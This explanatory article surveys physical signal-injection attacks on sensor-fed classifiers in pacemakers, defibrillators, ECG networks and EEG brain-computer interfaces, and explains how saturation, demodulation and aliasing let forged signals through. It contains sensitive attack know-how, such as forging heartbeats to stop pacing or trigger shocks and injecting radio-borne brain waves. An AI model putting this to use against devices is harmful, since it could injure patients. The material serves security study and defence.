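# Sensor manipulation attacks on safety-critical classifiers by attackers who do not know the model

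## How sensor signals reach a classifier and how an attacker can alter them

A sensor manipulation attack uses physical means, such as sound, light or radio waves, to change a sensor's readings so that a program relying on them makes errors. The attacker needs no access to the software. The basic step, in which the attacker adds their own signal to a measurement, is usually called signal injection. In many devices, the program that receives the measurement is a classifier, which sorts its input into categories, such as heart rhythms that need a shock and those that do not. A classifier is safety-critical if a wrong category can injure someone, as in medical devices, vehicles and robots.

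Engineers had long recorded that mobile phones disturb pacemakers and that loud noise disturbs gyroscopes (sensors that measure rotation), and they treated both as reliability problems. Security researchers later began to cause such disturbances on purpose, according to Giechaskiel and Rasmussen's survey *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2020). The first case was perhaps in 2009, with radio waves that a medical implant's ultrasound receiver picked up as sound. Every openly reported attack up to that survey had taken place in a laboratory. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a 2025 survey by Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, still found that attacks by sound and by radio typically have a short range and need bulky, expensive equipment. *SenTrojan* (2026) adds that an attack often works on only one kind of sensor, and that its effect is hard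 to sustain once the attacker stops transmitting.

### One measurement, from movement to decision

A fall detector worn on a patient's belt serves as an example. The device and its numbers are fictitious, but its parts are standard. When the patient moves, a tiny mass on springs lags behind its frame, which changes the gap between the mass and a fixed plate. This changes the capacitance, from which the circuit obtains a weak voltage. The part that turns the physical quantity into an electrical signal is the transducer. In *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World*, Yu, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) write the ideal case as $v(t) = \alpha\, s(t)$, where the voltage $v(t)$ is proportional to the physical signal $s(t)$ and the constant $\alpha$ is the sensor's sensitivity. Real transducers keep to this proportion over only part of their range.

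An amplifier increases the voltage, and a filter then weakens the frequencies that carry nothing useful. For the fall detector, suppose the classifier needs only the frequencies between 0 and 20 Hz (cycles per second), which are called the signal band. An analog-to-digital converter briefly holds the voltage 100 times a second and turns each held value into a number. Software divides the numbers into two-second stretches of 200 and passes each stretch to the classifier, which computes a score for "fall" and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The path from the movement to those 200 numbers is called the sensing chain.

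Accelerometers and microphones only receive signals. Radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, first send out a signal and then measure what comes back, but the receiving half of their chain has much the same parts.

An earlier survey under the same label, by Yan, Shin and colleagues, in *SoK*, put the chain into a compact notation in 2020. Component number $i$ takes in a signal $x_i$ and some noise $n_i$, and puts out

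$$x_{i+1} = f_i(x_i,\ n_i).$$

Once inside, the attacker's signal adds to the noise, so $n_i$ becomes $n_i + a'_i$. Each component processes the combined signal as if it were all measurement and passes the result on. The classifier receives only the last output, $y$. If a real fall and a burst of ultrasound produce the same $y$, the classifier must return the same decision for both, however well it was trained.

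A device can use cryptography to prove that data was not altered between the converter and the processor, but Giechaskiel and Rasmussen point out that there is no way to authenticate the measurement itself or the analog wiring ahead of the converter.

### What the attacker knows about the classifier

Most research on attacks against classifiers assumes that the attacker can alter the input and examines how they should choose the alteration, which depends on how much they know about the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, separates white-box from black-box attacks and covers the transfer of attacks between models under its own heading. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) makes similar distinctions. An attacker targeting the fall detector could be in any of four positions.

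- In a white-box attack, the attacker has the classifier's parameters and computes from them which small change to the 200 numbers would move the score most.
- In a query attack, which the machine-learning literature usually calls black-box, the attacker submits inputs, observes the outputs and adjusts.
- In a transfer attack, the attacker has no access to the target, builds or borrows a substitute model, works out an attack on that, and relies on the target making the same mistake.
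- In a model-agnostic attack, the attacker designs the signal without the classifier's parameters, outputs, training data or a substitute. All the design effort goes into the sensor.

A model-agnostic attack can easily become a query attack by accident. Xiao and colleagues note that most studies assume the attacker has no physical access to the victim's sensor but can judge success from indirect feedback, such as an indicator light or a change in the system's behaviour. If the light is the fall alarm and the attacker retunes the signal until it goes off, the attacker is reading the classifier's output, which makes this a query attack. The attack stays model-agnostic if the attacker buys the same accelerometer, studies it on a bench with no classifier attached, and then transmits without retuning.

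Xiao and colleagues use "black-box" and "white-box" to describe what an attacker must know about the *sensor*, and they state explicitly that they are not grading knowledge of the system. A black-box attack needs no specific knowledge of the sensor, while a white-box attack requires details such as the sensor's model or the frequencies to which it responds. They count ultrasound against microphones as black-box because practically all microphones share the flaw that makes it work. They count sound against accelerometers as white-box because the attacker must find the frequency at which that particular part vibrates. Neither label indicates whether the attacker knows anything about a classifier, so an attack they call white-box can still require no knowledge of the classifier.

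Giechaskiel, Zhang and Rasmussen (2019) divide knowledge the same way in *A Framework for Evaluating Security in the Presence of Signal Injection Attacks*. They describe a victim device by two functions, one for how an outside signal gets into the circuit and one for how the converter digitises the mixed signal, and they assume the attacker fully knows both. An attack succeeds if it disturbs the reading (a disrupting attack) or produces a waveform the attacker chose (a controlling attack). Their model ends at the converter's output and includes no classifier. That scope is sensible for engineers who want to harden a sensor, but it leaves open whether a wrong reading leads to a wrong decision.

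### In-band and out-of-band attacks

An in-band attack uses the kind of signal the sensor is designed to measure, within its intended range. For example, an attacker can fire infrared pulses at a lidar. An out-of-band attack changes the sensor's output with a signal outside that range or of a different physical kind. Researchers have put false speech into microphones with ultrasound, which is above a microphone's intended range of 20 Hz to 20 kHz, and with laser light.

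An attacker can also change the measured quantity itself, a possibility the surveys leave out. Pointing a hair dryer at a thermometer makes the heating system respond wrongly, but the thermometer correctly measures the warm air around it, so no redesign of the sensor would help.

Authors disagree about which attacks count as in-band. Yan and colleagues go by frequency alone, while Giechaskiel and Rasmussen consider whether the designers meant the interface to accept signals from outside. In a 2013 experiment, radio waves at the heart's own signal frequencies entered the leads of implanted heart devices. Yan and colleagues list that as in-band, but Giechaskiel and Rasmussen call it out-of-band because the leads should respond only to what touches them. They also disagree about a 2016 attack that used infrared light on the drip counter of an infusion pump, which itself works by infrared. Under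 the definitions at the start of this subsection, the radio attack is out-of-band, because radio waves are a different physical kind of signal from a voltage at the point of contact, and the infrared attack is in-band.

Xiao and colleagues criticize this inconsistency and rebuild the scheme around energy conversion. They distinguish seven kinds of physical signal: acoustic, optical, mechanical, thermal, magnetic, electromagnetic and electrical. These form a seven-by-seven grid in which each cell stands for one conversion. A sensor is open to injection if some path through the grid leads from the attacker's signal to the electrical column. The laser attack on microphones, for example, converts light to heat, heat to motion, and motion to voltage. They call a weakness "out-of-range" if the attacking signal is of the right kind but too strong or at the wrong frequency, and "cross-field" if the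 signal is of the wrong kind. They found that heat was the only cross-field route nobody had directly exploited, mainly because it is hard to send over a distance and slow to act.

The scheme also explains why product testing can miss such weaknesses. Manufacturers mostly test a sensor's accuracy on the signals it is designed to measure. Electromagnetic compatibility tests do apply outside signals, but Xiao and colleagues find that these tests cover limited frequency ranges and that data sheets do not document the unintended responses.

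An attacker's signal's effect on the classifier depends on spectral overlap, which means that the signal occupies frequencies in the signal band once it is inside the sensing chain. An in-band attack usually has this overlap from the start. An out-of-band attacker has to create it, because a high-frequency signal neither mixes with the slowly changing measurement nor easily gets past the filter. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen attribute the published attacks to five weaknesses: resonance, nonlinearity, improper filtering, poor shielding and insecure algorithms. Inside the sensing chain, these weaknesses amount to four physical effects.

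### Saturation and resonance

The simplest way to alter a sensor signal is to saturate a component. Every component has a maximum output. An amplifier cannot exceed its supply voltage, and a light sensor can free only a limited number of charge carriers. Past that limit, the output stays constant however the input changes, so an attacker can erase the real measurement with a strong enough signal, such as a bright laser aimed at a camera.

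Saturation can also turn a fast vibration into a false constant signal. A fast wave that swings evenly around zero has an average of zero, so a filter that keeps only slow signals removes it completely. If the wave swings between −2 and +2 but the amplifier cuts off everything above +1, the average falls to about −0.22. The filter passes that average because it is constant. In the fall detector, a vibration far too fast to be human movement would therefore appear as a steady acceleration in one direction. This happens only when the clipping is uneven, because cutting the tops and bottoms equally would leave the average at zero.

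Resonance makes an attacker's signal large enough to affect a sensor's output. A mass on springs has a natural frequency, and repeated pushes at that frequency add to the existing motion, so even a modest sound can build up a large vibration. Xiao and colleagues write the unwanted signal as $A\cos(\omega_a t + \phi)$, where $\omega_a$ is the frequency of the sound. The electrical counterpart is a wire acting as an antenna, which works best when its length is near a quarter of the radio wavelength.

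Small size therefore protects some components from radio signals. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen left open in 2020 whether radio waves could inject signals into a chip that contains both the sensor and the converter. The 2025 survey reports that ordinary radio interference rarely succeeds against the micromechanical sensors in such chips, and suggests that the conductors inside, which are only micrometres long, are too short to pick it up. Sound can still interfere with these sensors.

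At resonance, the mass in an accelerometer vibrates at the same frequency as the sound driving it. That frequency is well above the signal band, so a later component in the signal chain must shift the signal to a frequency that reaches the classifier. Yan and colleagues divide every attack into steps that inject a signal and steps that shape it, and a defender needs to block only one step to stop the attack. They found that five steps or fewer describe many of the known attacks.

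### Demodulation

Radio engineers send a slow signal, such as speech, by using it to vary the strength of a much faster wave, called the carrier. Recovering the slow signal is called demodulation, and a radio contains a circuit for this. Any component whose output is not strictly proportional to its input can also demodulate a signal, even if it was not designed to.

Let the attacker's slow signal be $m\cos\omega t$, where $m$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly it varies the carrier. The carrier is $\cos\Omega t$, with $\Omega$ much larger than $\omega$. The wave that arrives at the amplifier is

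$$x(t) = (1 + m\cos\omega t)\cos\Omega t .$$

A perfect amplifier would multiply this by a constant $a_1$. The result contains only the frequencies $\Omega$, $\Omega+\omega$ and $\Omega-\omega$, all of them fast, and a filter after the amplifier would remove the lot. A real amplifier adds a small squared term, so that its output is $a_1 x + a_2 x^2$ plus still smaller terms. Squaring the wave gives

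$$x^2 = (1 + m\cos\omega t)^2 \cos^2\Omega t = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + m\cos\omega t)^2\,(1 + \cos 2\Omega t).$$

The piece with $\cos 2\Omega t$ is fast, and the filter removes it. The rest is slow. Multiplying out the bracket and replacing $\cos^2\omega t$ by $\tfrac{1}{2}(1+\cos 2\omega t)$ leaves

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{m^2}{4} + m\cos\omega t + \tfrac{m^2}{4}\cos 2\omega t .$$

The first two terms are a constant offset. The third is the attacker's signal at its own low frequency, with the carrier removed, and the last is its second harmonic, at twice that frequency. The harmonic is $m/4$ times as strong as the signal, so an attacker can get a cleaner copy by keeping $m$ small, but this also makes the signal weaker. The offset, signal and harmonic all grow with the square of the carrier's strength. If $m$ is zero, the attacker sends a plain tone and the offset of one half remains, which is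 enough to push a reading steadily up or down.

The squared term is small in a good amplifier, but it is hardly ever zero. The diodes that protect a chip's inputs from static electricity can have a similar effect because they clip whatever exceeds the permitted voltage. In tests from 2019 that Giechaskiel and Rasmussen summarise, all six analog-to-digital converters, from four manufacturers, recovered a slow signal from a modulated fast one, though some distorted the attacker's smooth wave into something closer to a sawtooth. Most of those tests fed the signal in by wire, and the radio test covered only five centimetres, so they show that demodulation is widespread but provide little evidence about range. In their 2025 survey, Xiao and colleagues repeatedly identify amplifier nonlinearity as the step that turns injected ultrasound and radio waves into false readings.

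### Aliasing

The last effect can occur even with a flawless amplifier if the converter samples too slowly. A converter can accurately represent only frequencies below half its sampling rate. The fall detector takes 100 samples a second, so its limit is 50 Hz.

Suppose a tone of 1,003 Hz reaches the converter. Between one sample and the next, a hundredth of a second later, the tone goes through 10.03 cycles. The ten whole cycles leave no trace, because a wave looks the same after a whole cycle. Only the extra 0.03 of a cycle shows. For sample number $n$,

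$$\cos\!\left(2\pi\cdot 1003\cdot \tfrac{n}{100}\right) = \cos\!\left(2\pi\cdot 10\,n + 2\pi\cdot 0.03\,n\right) = \cos\!\left(2\pi\cdot 3\cdot \tfrac{n}{100}\right).$$

At 100 samples a second, a 1,003 Hz tone advances by a whole number of cycles plus 0.03 of a cycle between samples. The extra 0.03 adds up to three cycles a second, so the recorded wave has a frequency of 3 Hz, well within the range of human movement. In general, the false frequency is the distance from the tone's frequency to the nearest multiple of the sampling rate, here $1003 - 1000$. A tone of exactly 1,000 Hz would be recorded as a constant.

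The attacker's control is also sensitive to small changes in the converter's clock. If the clock runs a tenth of a percent fast, at 100.1 samples a second, the nearest multiple of the sampling rate becomes 1,001 Hz and the false wave drops from 3 Hz to 2 Hz. An attacker who wants to produce a particular reading must keep adjusting for this drift, but one who only wants to disturb the reading can ignore it.

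Designers put a filter ahead of the converter to prevent aliasing. The converter's own holding circuit, a resistor and a capacitor, is already a weak filter, but Giechaskiel and colleagues found that its cutoff often lies above the sampling rate, so it helps little. A separate filter helps more but still lets some of the signal through. The simplest type, with its cutoff at 50 Hz, would pass about 5 percent of a 1,003 Hz tone, which may be enough for an attack if resonance has made the tone very large.

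Software cannot use frequency to separate these false signals from real ones. Suppose the fall detector's program removes everything above 20 Hz from its 200 numbers before the classifier receives them. The 3 Hz wave still passes, and no other frequency filter in software could single it out, because the numbers are identical to those that a real 3 Hz movement would produce. The demodulated signal is also at $\omega$ by the time it reaches the software, and nothing in that component shows that it arrived on a carrier. A filter can use the original difference in frequency only in the analog circuit, before the component that demodulates the signal and before the converter that samples it. Yan and colleagues add that a sharp filter placed after a saturated or nonlinear amplifier removes what is left of the fast signal, which may have been the only trace of the attack.

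## Radio interference injected into heart signals

Heart muscle contracts when an electrical wave passes through it, and the wave produces a small voltage on the skin. An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a recording of that voltage, about one millivolt, between electrodes on the body. Pacemakers and implanted defibrillators measure the same activity from inside the body, through wires called leads that run along a vein into the heart.

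A heart beating 66 times a minute repeats its pattern at 1.1 Hz, but the pattern also contains higher frequencies. Its tallest part, the QRS complex, marks the contraction of the two main chambers (the ventricles) and needs higher frequencies than a slow wave because it is a narrow spike. For a program that classifies single beats, Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, kept frequencies from 0.5 to 50 Hz. Implants amplify a wider range, from about 0.1 Hz to 1,000 Hz. Some ordinary noise falls inside the signal band. For example, a moving patient produces disturbances at 1 to 10 Hz that software can mistake for a QRS complex.

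Any wire in a changing electromagnetic field picks up a voltage, and an implant's lead is a long wire connected to an amplifier for millivolt signals. Modern implants reduce the problem by running two conductors in one lead and measuring the voltage difference between them, which cancels interference that reaches both equally. The cancellation is imperfect because the inner conductor extends about 2.4 cm beyond the outer one at the heart end, so a radio signal can induce different voltages in the two. In *Ghost Talk*, Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues (2013) found that the paired design cut the injected signal by 30 decibels, so an attacker would need a thousand times the power for the same effect.

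### The Ghost Talk experiments

The team began with an external ECG machine connected to a patient simulator, an electrical stand-in for a body. They set the simulator to ventricular fibrillation, in which the ventricles quiver and pump almost no blood, and transmitted an imitation of a steady heartbeat. After a minute or two, the machine reported a pulse of 66 beats per minute. On a real ward, that reading would hide a cardiac arrest. The conditions heavily favoured the attacker, though, because the team had left two leads unplugged and placed them within 5 cm of the antenna.

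They then tested one pacemaker and three defibrillators. At least three of the four devices dated from 2005 to 2007. A pacemaker stimulates the heart only when it detects no natural beat, so a forged beat can prevent it from stimulating a heart that has stopped. A defibrillator also detects dangerous rhythms and delivers a strong shock in response. To provoke a shock, the team transmitted a recording of a patient's fibrillation. The table gives the median of the greatest distances at which each device responded.

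| Device | Pacing stopped, open air | Shock, open air | Pacing stopped, device and leads in salt water | Pacing stopped, only lead tips in salt water | Pacing stopped, synthetic body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medtronic Adapta (pacemaker) | 1.40 m | not applicable | no effect | 3 cm | untested |
| Medtronic InSync Sentry | 1.57 m | 1.67 m | no effect | 5 cm | 8 cm |
| Boston Scientific Cognis 100-D | 1.34 m | no shock | no effect | untested | untested |
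| St. Jude Promote | 0.68 m | no shock | no effect | untested | untested |

The paper's summary gives a range that fell to under 5 cm with leads and devices immersed in salt water, but the detailed results are more reassuring. That range was measured with only the lead tips wet and the device dry. With everything submerged, the forged signal still appeared in the device's recording but never stopped the pacing. Salt water conducts, so it probably evens out the voltage between the lead's two contacts. The team saw that voltage difference almost vanish once the tips were wet, though a stronger transmitter could restore it.

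For the synthetic body, a cardiologist threaded the lead into a model heart with salt water flowing through it. The attack's range was 8 cm, about a twentieth of its range in open air. That figure comes from only two trials, while the open-air figures come from 20 trials per device, except for the St. Jude, which had 8. No device gave a shock in salt water. Foo Kune and colleagues saw no urgent risk to public health, but they expected stronger transmitters to reach further.

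Nobody seems to have tested that expectation on a heart device since. Jiang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Security of Cyber-physical Systems Under Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks*, reviewed more than 80 publications up to August 2025, and *Ghost Talk* is the only attack on cardiac leads in their table. They add that claims that better equipment would extend an attack's range remain largely unverified across the field. It is therefore unclear how implants now on sale would respond.

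The attack did not require knowing how the devices recognise a rhythm. It does not quite meet the strict definition of a model-agnostic attack, because the team used the devices' reactions in the open-air tests to find waveforms that had a measurable effect. The fibrillation recording comes closest to meeting the definition, since anyone could choose it knowing only that defibrillators respond to fibrillation. Jiang and colleagues class the work as a disrupting attack, but "controlling" seems the better word for the one defibrillator that gave a shock, because the researchers wanted that output.

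### Why the filters let a forged beat through

The input filters in heart devices work against high-frequency radio signals. The team took a pacemaker apart and found that its first filter weakened signals in the hundreds of megahertz by 30 to 40 decibels. In the external ECG test, a high-frequency signal did not show up on the screen even though it put more than 10 millivolts on the leads, ten times the heart's own voltage.

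The attackers transmitted at the frequencies of the heartbeat, so their signal already overlapped with it on entering the lead and did not need to be demodulated. A filter that removed the signal would also remove the patient's heartbeat. The industry standard for testing implants against interference treats the implant's sensing range as a zone where even weak emissions are likely to interfere, because the device cannot filter aggressively there.

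A 50 Hz radio wave is 6,000 km long, and a lead is far too short to be a good antenna for it, so the attacker has to use more power or come closer.

### Beats computed from a known classifier

The devices targeted in 2013 used fixed rules to recognise heart rhythms. Researchers have since trained neural networks to read ECGs, and these are vulnerable to white-box attacks. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2020) computed one in *ECGadv* against a network that classifies recordings of about 30 seconds as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm of the upper chambers), other rhythms or noise.

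One version of their attack assumes that the attacker can edit the stored recording. It computes a change that flips the network's decision but stays smooth, meaning that the differences between neighbouring points of the change vary little. Three cardiologists who read a sample of these altered recordings gave every one the same diagnosis as its original. The other version imitates an injection into a live ECG. The attacker does not know when the recording starts and cannot use frequencies that the device filters out, so the change must work at any time shift and avoid those frequencies. This version succeeded in 99.64 percent of cases, including on recordings that had not been used to compute the change.

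Chen and colleagues tested their attack only in software because they lacked equipment such as a patient simulator. They pointed to *Ghost Talk* for a way to carry it out physically. Their best results required a disturbance as long as the whole recording, and the success rate usually fell considerably with shorter ones.

Ono and colleagues took the idea to a person a year later. Their target was a network that labels single beats as normal, S (a premature beat that starts above the ventricles), V (a premature beat that starts in them), a fusion of V and normal, or unclassifiable. It labelled 93.4 percent of test beats correctly. They computed a short waveform $a$, which they call an adversarial beat, by maximising

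$$\mathbb{E}_{b,\,x}\left[\log P\big(y_t \mid b + T(a;x)\big)\right] - \lambda \sum_f M(f)\,|\hat a(f)| .$$

Here $b$ is a heartbeat from the training data, $T(a;x)$ is the waveform shifted in time by a random amount $x$, and $P$ is the probability that the network assigns to the attacker's chosen label $y_t$. The first term rewards a waveform that works on any beat at any position. In the second term, $\hat a(f)$ is the strength of the waveform at frequency $f$, and $M(f)$ is 1 wherever the ECG's filter would remove the signal and 0 elsewhere, so the term penalizes frequencies that the filter would remove. The constant $\lambda$ sets the size of this penalty. Because the computation requires $P$, this is a white-box attack. The team also kept the waveform small, since a large one would make the software count extra heartbeats.

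In the physical test, electrodes on a healthy volunteer's chest were connected to an ECG circuit, and the researchers added the adversarial beats to the circuit's output by wire, not by radio. Their equipment also measured the volunteer's heartbeat to match the timing and size of each injection to it. They ran ten trials with each of the two waveforms and ten without injections. Each trial lasted 120 seconds, and each attack trial contained 40 injections.

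The S waveform produced about 5 extra S beats per trial (12.5 percent of injections), and the V waveform produced about 3 extra V beats (7.5 percent). In software, the same waveforms succeeded 65.4 and 56.2 percent of the time. Ono and colleagues suspect that hardware noise and inexact scaling to the length of each beat caused the drop. Even without an attack, the classifier got about 7.8 percent of the volunteer's beats wrong, mostly by calling them S. At an ordinary heart rate, that is around ten false beats per trial, twice as many as the S waveform added.

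### Whether a copied beat would do as well

Ono and colleagues did not inject a copied abnormal beat for comparison, so their results cannot show how much knowledge of the model contributed. A copied beat might well have worked better. Their classifier recognised most real V beats, and a real V beat inserted between two of the volunteer's own would probably have reached it as a separate beat and been labelled V. An accurate classifier helps this kind of attacker, because the attack depends on the inserted beat being labelled as the type it imitates.

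The main argument for the computed attack, made by Chen and colleagues, is that it is harder to detect. ECGs are almost as distinctive as fingerprints, so a system that compares each recording with the patient's earlier ones could notice another person's heartbeat, whereas a subtle change leaves the patient's own pattern intact. The physical version lost much of this advantage. Ono and colleagues concede that their injections look like prominent noise and would make a specialist suspicious at a glance. They conclude that the plausible attacker is a hospital employee with access to both the device and the model.

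Copied or imitated signals have done well in tests on other tasks. In *Broken Hearted* (2017), researchers fed recorded heartbeats into the Nymi Band, a wristband that identifies its wearer by ECG. It accepted 81 percent of the forgeries made from data collected on the band itself.

The newest tests concern other kinds of heart sensor. Many watches measure the pulse by photoplethysmography (PPG), which shines light into the skin and records how much comes back. In *Liquid Crystal Mimics Your Heart*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) imitated this changing light with a cheap liquid-crystal device. The attack is in-band, meaning that it uses the kind of signal the sensor is built to measure, and the device must be physically in front of the sensor. *Know Me by My Pulse* (2025), from the same month, proposes identifying people by their wrist pulse and describes forging a live pulse on several light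 channels as "far beyond current commodity threat models". Such a cheap device puts that judgement in doubt, although the same paper suggests switching the lights in a random pattern, which would make imitation harder.

Radar can measure a heartbeat from across a room, and researchers at Rice University have built a programmable reflecting surface that sends back a false one. "You can program the device with any heartbeat pattern you like," one of them says in Rice University's *Scientists camouflage heart rate from invasive radar-based surveillance* (2026). The surface fooled the radar in 98 percent of tests, according to *Researchers Warn of mmWave Heart-Monitoring Privacy Risks*. The researchers intend it to protect people from covert monitoring, but a radar that monitors patients would be vulnerable to the same deception.

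### The cardiac probe

Foo Kune and colleagues proposed that an implant should test the heart itself, because no filter can separate a forged beat from a real one. The implant first uses its communication antenna to estimate the surrounding interference, then subtracts what it can from the signal on the lead. If too much interference remains, it tests the heart.

1. The implant detects a peak that looks like a heartbeat.
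2. It immediately sends a weak pacing pulse into the heart muscle.
3. It listens for about 200 milliseconds.

Muscle that has just contracted cannot contract again for a short time, called the absolute refractory period. If the peak was real, the pulse therefore has no effect and the lead stays quiet. If a second peak appears, either the muscle responded to the pulse, so the first peak was false, or the attacker injected another false peak. The implant should distrust the signal in both cases.

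The researchers tried the probe only on a simulated heart with a stable rhythm. A pulse during the refractory period produced no response, while a later one produced a clear response within 40 milliseconds.

An attacker can pass the test if the forged peak happens to fall just after a real beat, when the muscle cannot respond. For someone who cannot see the heart's signal, the chance of this is

$$p = \frac{t_{\text{refractory}}}{t_{\text{beat}}},$$

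the length of the refractory period divided by the time between beats. With 200 milliseconds and one beat per second, $p$ is 0.2. Five independent probes would bring it down to $0.2^5$, or about 1 in 3,000. Foo Kune and colleagues call $p^n$ a lower bound for $n$ probes, because the attacker's pulses are not independent. If the forged rhythm happened to match the patient's, one lucky hit would make all the following ones lucky too, and the chance would stay near 1 in 5.

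The calculation also assumes that the attacker cannot measure the heartbeat. This would not hold for equipment like that of Ono and colleagues, which reads the ECG before injecting interference. The defence also requires a lead that can stimulate the heart, so it cannot be used in external ECG machines or watches.

Foo Kune and colleagues write that the medical side needs more study. When the peak is forged, the implant stimulates the heart at an arbitrary point in its cycle, and a badly timed stimulus can disturb the rhythm. For a patient whose heart is not beating on its own, the same pulse would help, because it supplies the beat that the attacker was suppressing. Real fibrillation is harder to handle because its peaks come so quickly that a second one could arrive within 200 milliseconds with no attacker present. The implant might then treat a rhythm that calls for a shock as suspect.

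The implant also needs a safe fallback for when it detects that the signal from its lead is unreliable. A pacemaker can ignore the signal and pace at a fixed rate, though this can compete with the patient's natural beats. It can also sound an alarm so that the patient moves away from the transmitter. A defibrillator has no equivalent of fixed-rate pacing, because it needs a reliable signal to determine whether to give a shock.

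## Radio signals and flickering images that disturb brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface turns electrical activity in the brain into commands for a machine, such as a wheelchair, a robotic arm or an on-screen keyboard. Some interfaces use electrodes surgically placed in or on the brain, but most use an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the voltages between electrodes on the scalp. These voltages amount to microvolts (millionths of a volt), while the heart produces about a thousand microvolts at the skin. An attacker therefore needs to inject far less voltage to drown out a brain signal than to drown out a heartbeat.

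Large groups of brain cells that fire in step produce rhythms, which researchers sort by frequency. The theta band covers about 4 to 7 Hz, the alpha band 8 to 12 Hz and the beta band about 12 to 30 Hz, though the exact limits vary slightly between authors. The mu rhythm has the same frequencies as alpha but comes from the part of the brain that controls movement. It weakens when a person moves or only imagines moving. Imagining a movement of the right hand weakens it mainly on the left side of the head, and vice versa, so the pattern across the electrodes helps indicate which movement the person is imagining.

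### How a classifier reads an imagined movement

An EEG-based brain-computer interface records brain signals, cleans them, classifies them and carries out the matching command. Chowdhury and Hossain (2026), in *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure*, used a public dataset in which nine people imagined moving their left hand, right hand, feet or tongue. Twenty-two electrodes each recorded 250 samples a second. For each attempt, the researchers kept four seconds of signal and only the frequencies between 8 and 32 Hz, which include the mu and beta rhythms. They converted this signal into an image showing its strength by time and frequency, and a neural network classified each image as one of the four movements.

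The quantity that matters is how far a rhythm weakens compared with rest. If $P_{\text{rest}}$ is the rhythm's power at rest and $P_{\text{task}}$ its power while the person imagines a movement, the relative change is

$$D = \frac{P_{\text{task}} - P_{\text{rest}}}{P_{\text{rest}}} .$$

In an invented example, the power falls from 100 at rest to 60 during the task, so $D$ is −40 percent. An attacker who adds an unrelated signal of power 300 in the same band raises these values to 400 and 360, which shrinks $D$ to −10 percent. An attacker who could somehow weaken the resting rhythm to 70 without changing the 60 would shrink $D$ to −14 percent. In both cases, the classifier has a much smaller relative change in power to distinguish the movement from rest.

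Other interfaces use steady-state visual evoked potentials, which are rhythms that the visual part of the brain produces when someone watches a steadily flickering light. The rhythm has the same rate as the flicker, so a designer can give each key of an on-screen keyboard its own flicker rate and have the software type whichever key's rate appears in the EEG. Such a keyboard would also type a letter if a radio transmitter added the matching rhythm to the EEG signal.

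### False brain waves by radio

Armengol-Urpi, Kovacs and Sarma (2023), in *Brain-Hack*, injected false brain waves into EEG equipment from a distance. They varied the strength of a high-frequency radio carrier to match the brain wave they wanted to forge. According to Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, the electrode wires acted as antennas and the nonlinear amplifiers demodulated the signal, which makes *Brain-Hack* an out-of-band attack. Short wires pick up the high-frequency carrier much better than the low frequencies that the *Ghost Talk* team had to use.

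The attack worked on all three devices the team tested: a research-grade device from Neuroelectrics, an open-source one from OpenBCI and a consumer headband called Muse. The team also took over three interfaces. The clearest case of control was a virtual keyboard, which they made enter any character they wanted. They also crashed a drone and made a meditation program falsely report a meditative state.

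Bagley and colleagues put the attack's range at about three metres, which would cover an adjoining room or the next seat on a bus. They write that the attack worked through walls and, if strong enough, could fully override the user's real signals. The effect still weakened with distance and obstructions, as Vicki Xu, a Harvard student, wrote in a 2024 article about the study.

To type a chosen letter, an attacker has to know which rhythm the keyboard treats as that letter. The attacker could learn this from a manual or a purchased copy of the interface, without knowing the classifier's parameters. Bagley and colleagues make the same point about forged brain signals in general, which need not look like real brain activity as long as they reproduce the features that the system extracts. They consider EEG harder to forge than a heartbeat when the system also compares the electrodes with each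 other, because the attacker must then reproduce the pattern across the whole scalp. A single transmitter sends much the same wave to every wire, so such a system should be harder to fool with one transmitter.

The Muse attack is listed in public databases of security flaws. The copy of the entry at Vulners, a vulnerability database, lists its severity as 6.5 out of 10, or medium. The entry describes the attack as a denial of service, but its scoring lists no effect on availability and a high effect on integrity. The scoring seems right, because the app kept working but reported the wrong thing. The entry also lists the app's failure to give a warning when the headband receives a strong radio carrier.

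### False seizures in a watermelon

A wrong meditation score harms nobody, but Armengol-Urpi and colleagues warn that the same method could lead to severe misdiagnoses in clinical EEG tests. Hossen, Tu and Hei (2023) had examined that risk a few months earlier in *A First Look at the Security of EEG-based Systems and Intelligent Algorithms*. They set out to attack epileptic-seizure classifiers without access to the model or its data.

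The researchers put an electrode cap on a watermelon, whose surface conducts electricity much as a scalp does, and transmitted signals to it from about one metre away. Some signals were plain tones, and others were random noise filtered to a single brain-wave band. They recorded what the EEG device picked up, scaled the recordings to the amplitude of real EEG signals and added them to a public dataset of 500 EEG segments, 100 of which show seizures. Before classification, a filter kept only the frequencies from 0.53 to 40 Hz. The table gives the accuracy of six classifiers, in percent.

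| Classifier | No attack | 10 Hz tone | Theta noise | Alpha noise | Beta noise | 50 Hz tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 99.2 | 47.2 | 67.2 | 94.4 | 20.0 | 96.0 |
| Support vector machine | 99.2 | 28.8 | 27.2 | 97.6 | 20.0 | 40.0 |
| Decision tree | 97.6 | 88.0 | 61.6 | 84.8 | 92.8 | 92.8 |
| Random forest | 99.2 | 83.2 | 20.0 | 77.6 | 92.0 | 96.0 |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.8 | 79.2 | 27.2 | 97.6 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
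| Neural network | 99.2 | 36.8 | 20.0 | 21.6 | 86.4 | 99.2 |

Under theta noise, the random forest and the neural network labeled everything a seizure, so they scored exactly 20 percent, the share of seizures in the data. A seizure is a burst of excessive electrical activity, and almost any added signal makes a recording look more active, which probably explains why nearly all the errors were false alarms. Hossen and colleagues write that such attacks could also hide a real seizure, but their results give this little support, and they leave finding waves that would produce a chosen error to future work. Constant false alarms are still dangerous, because staff may stop responding to the detector.

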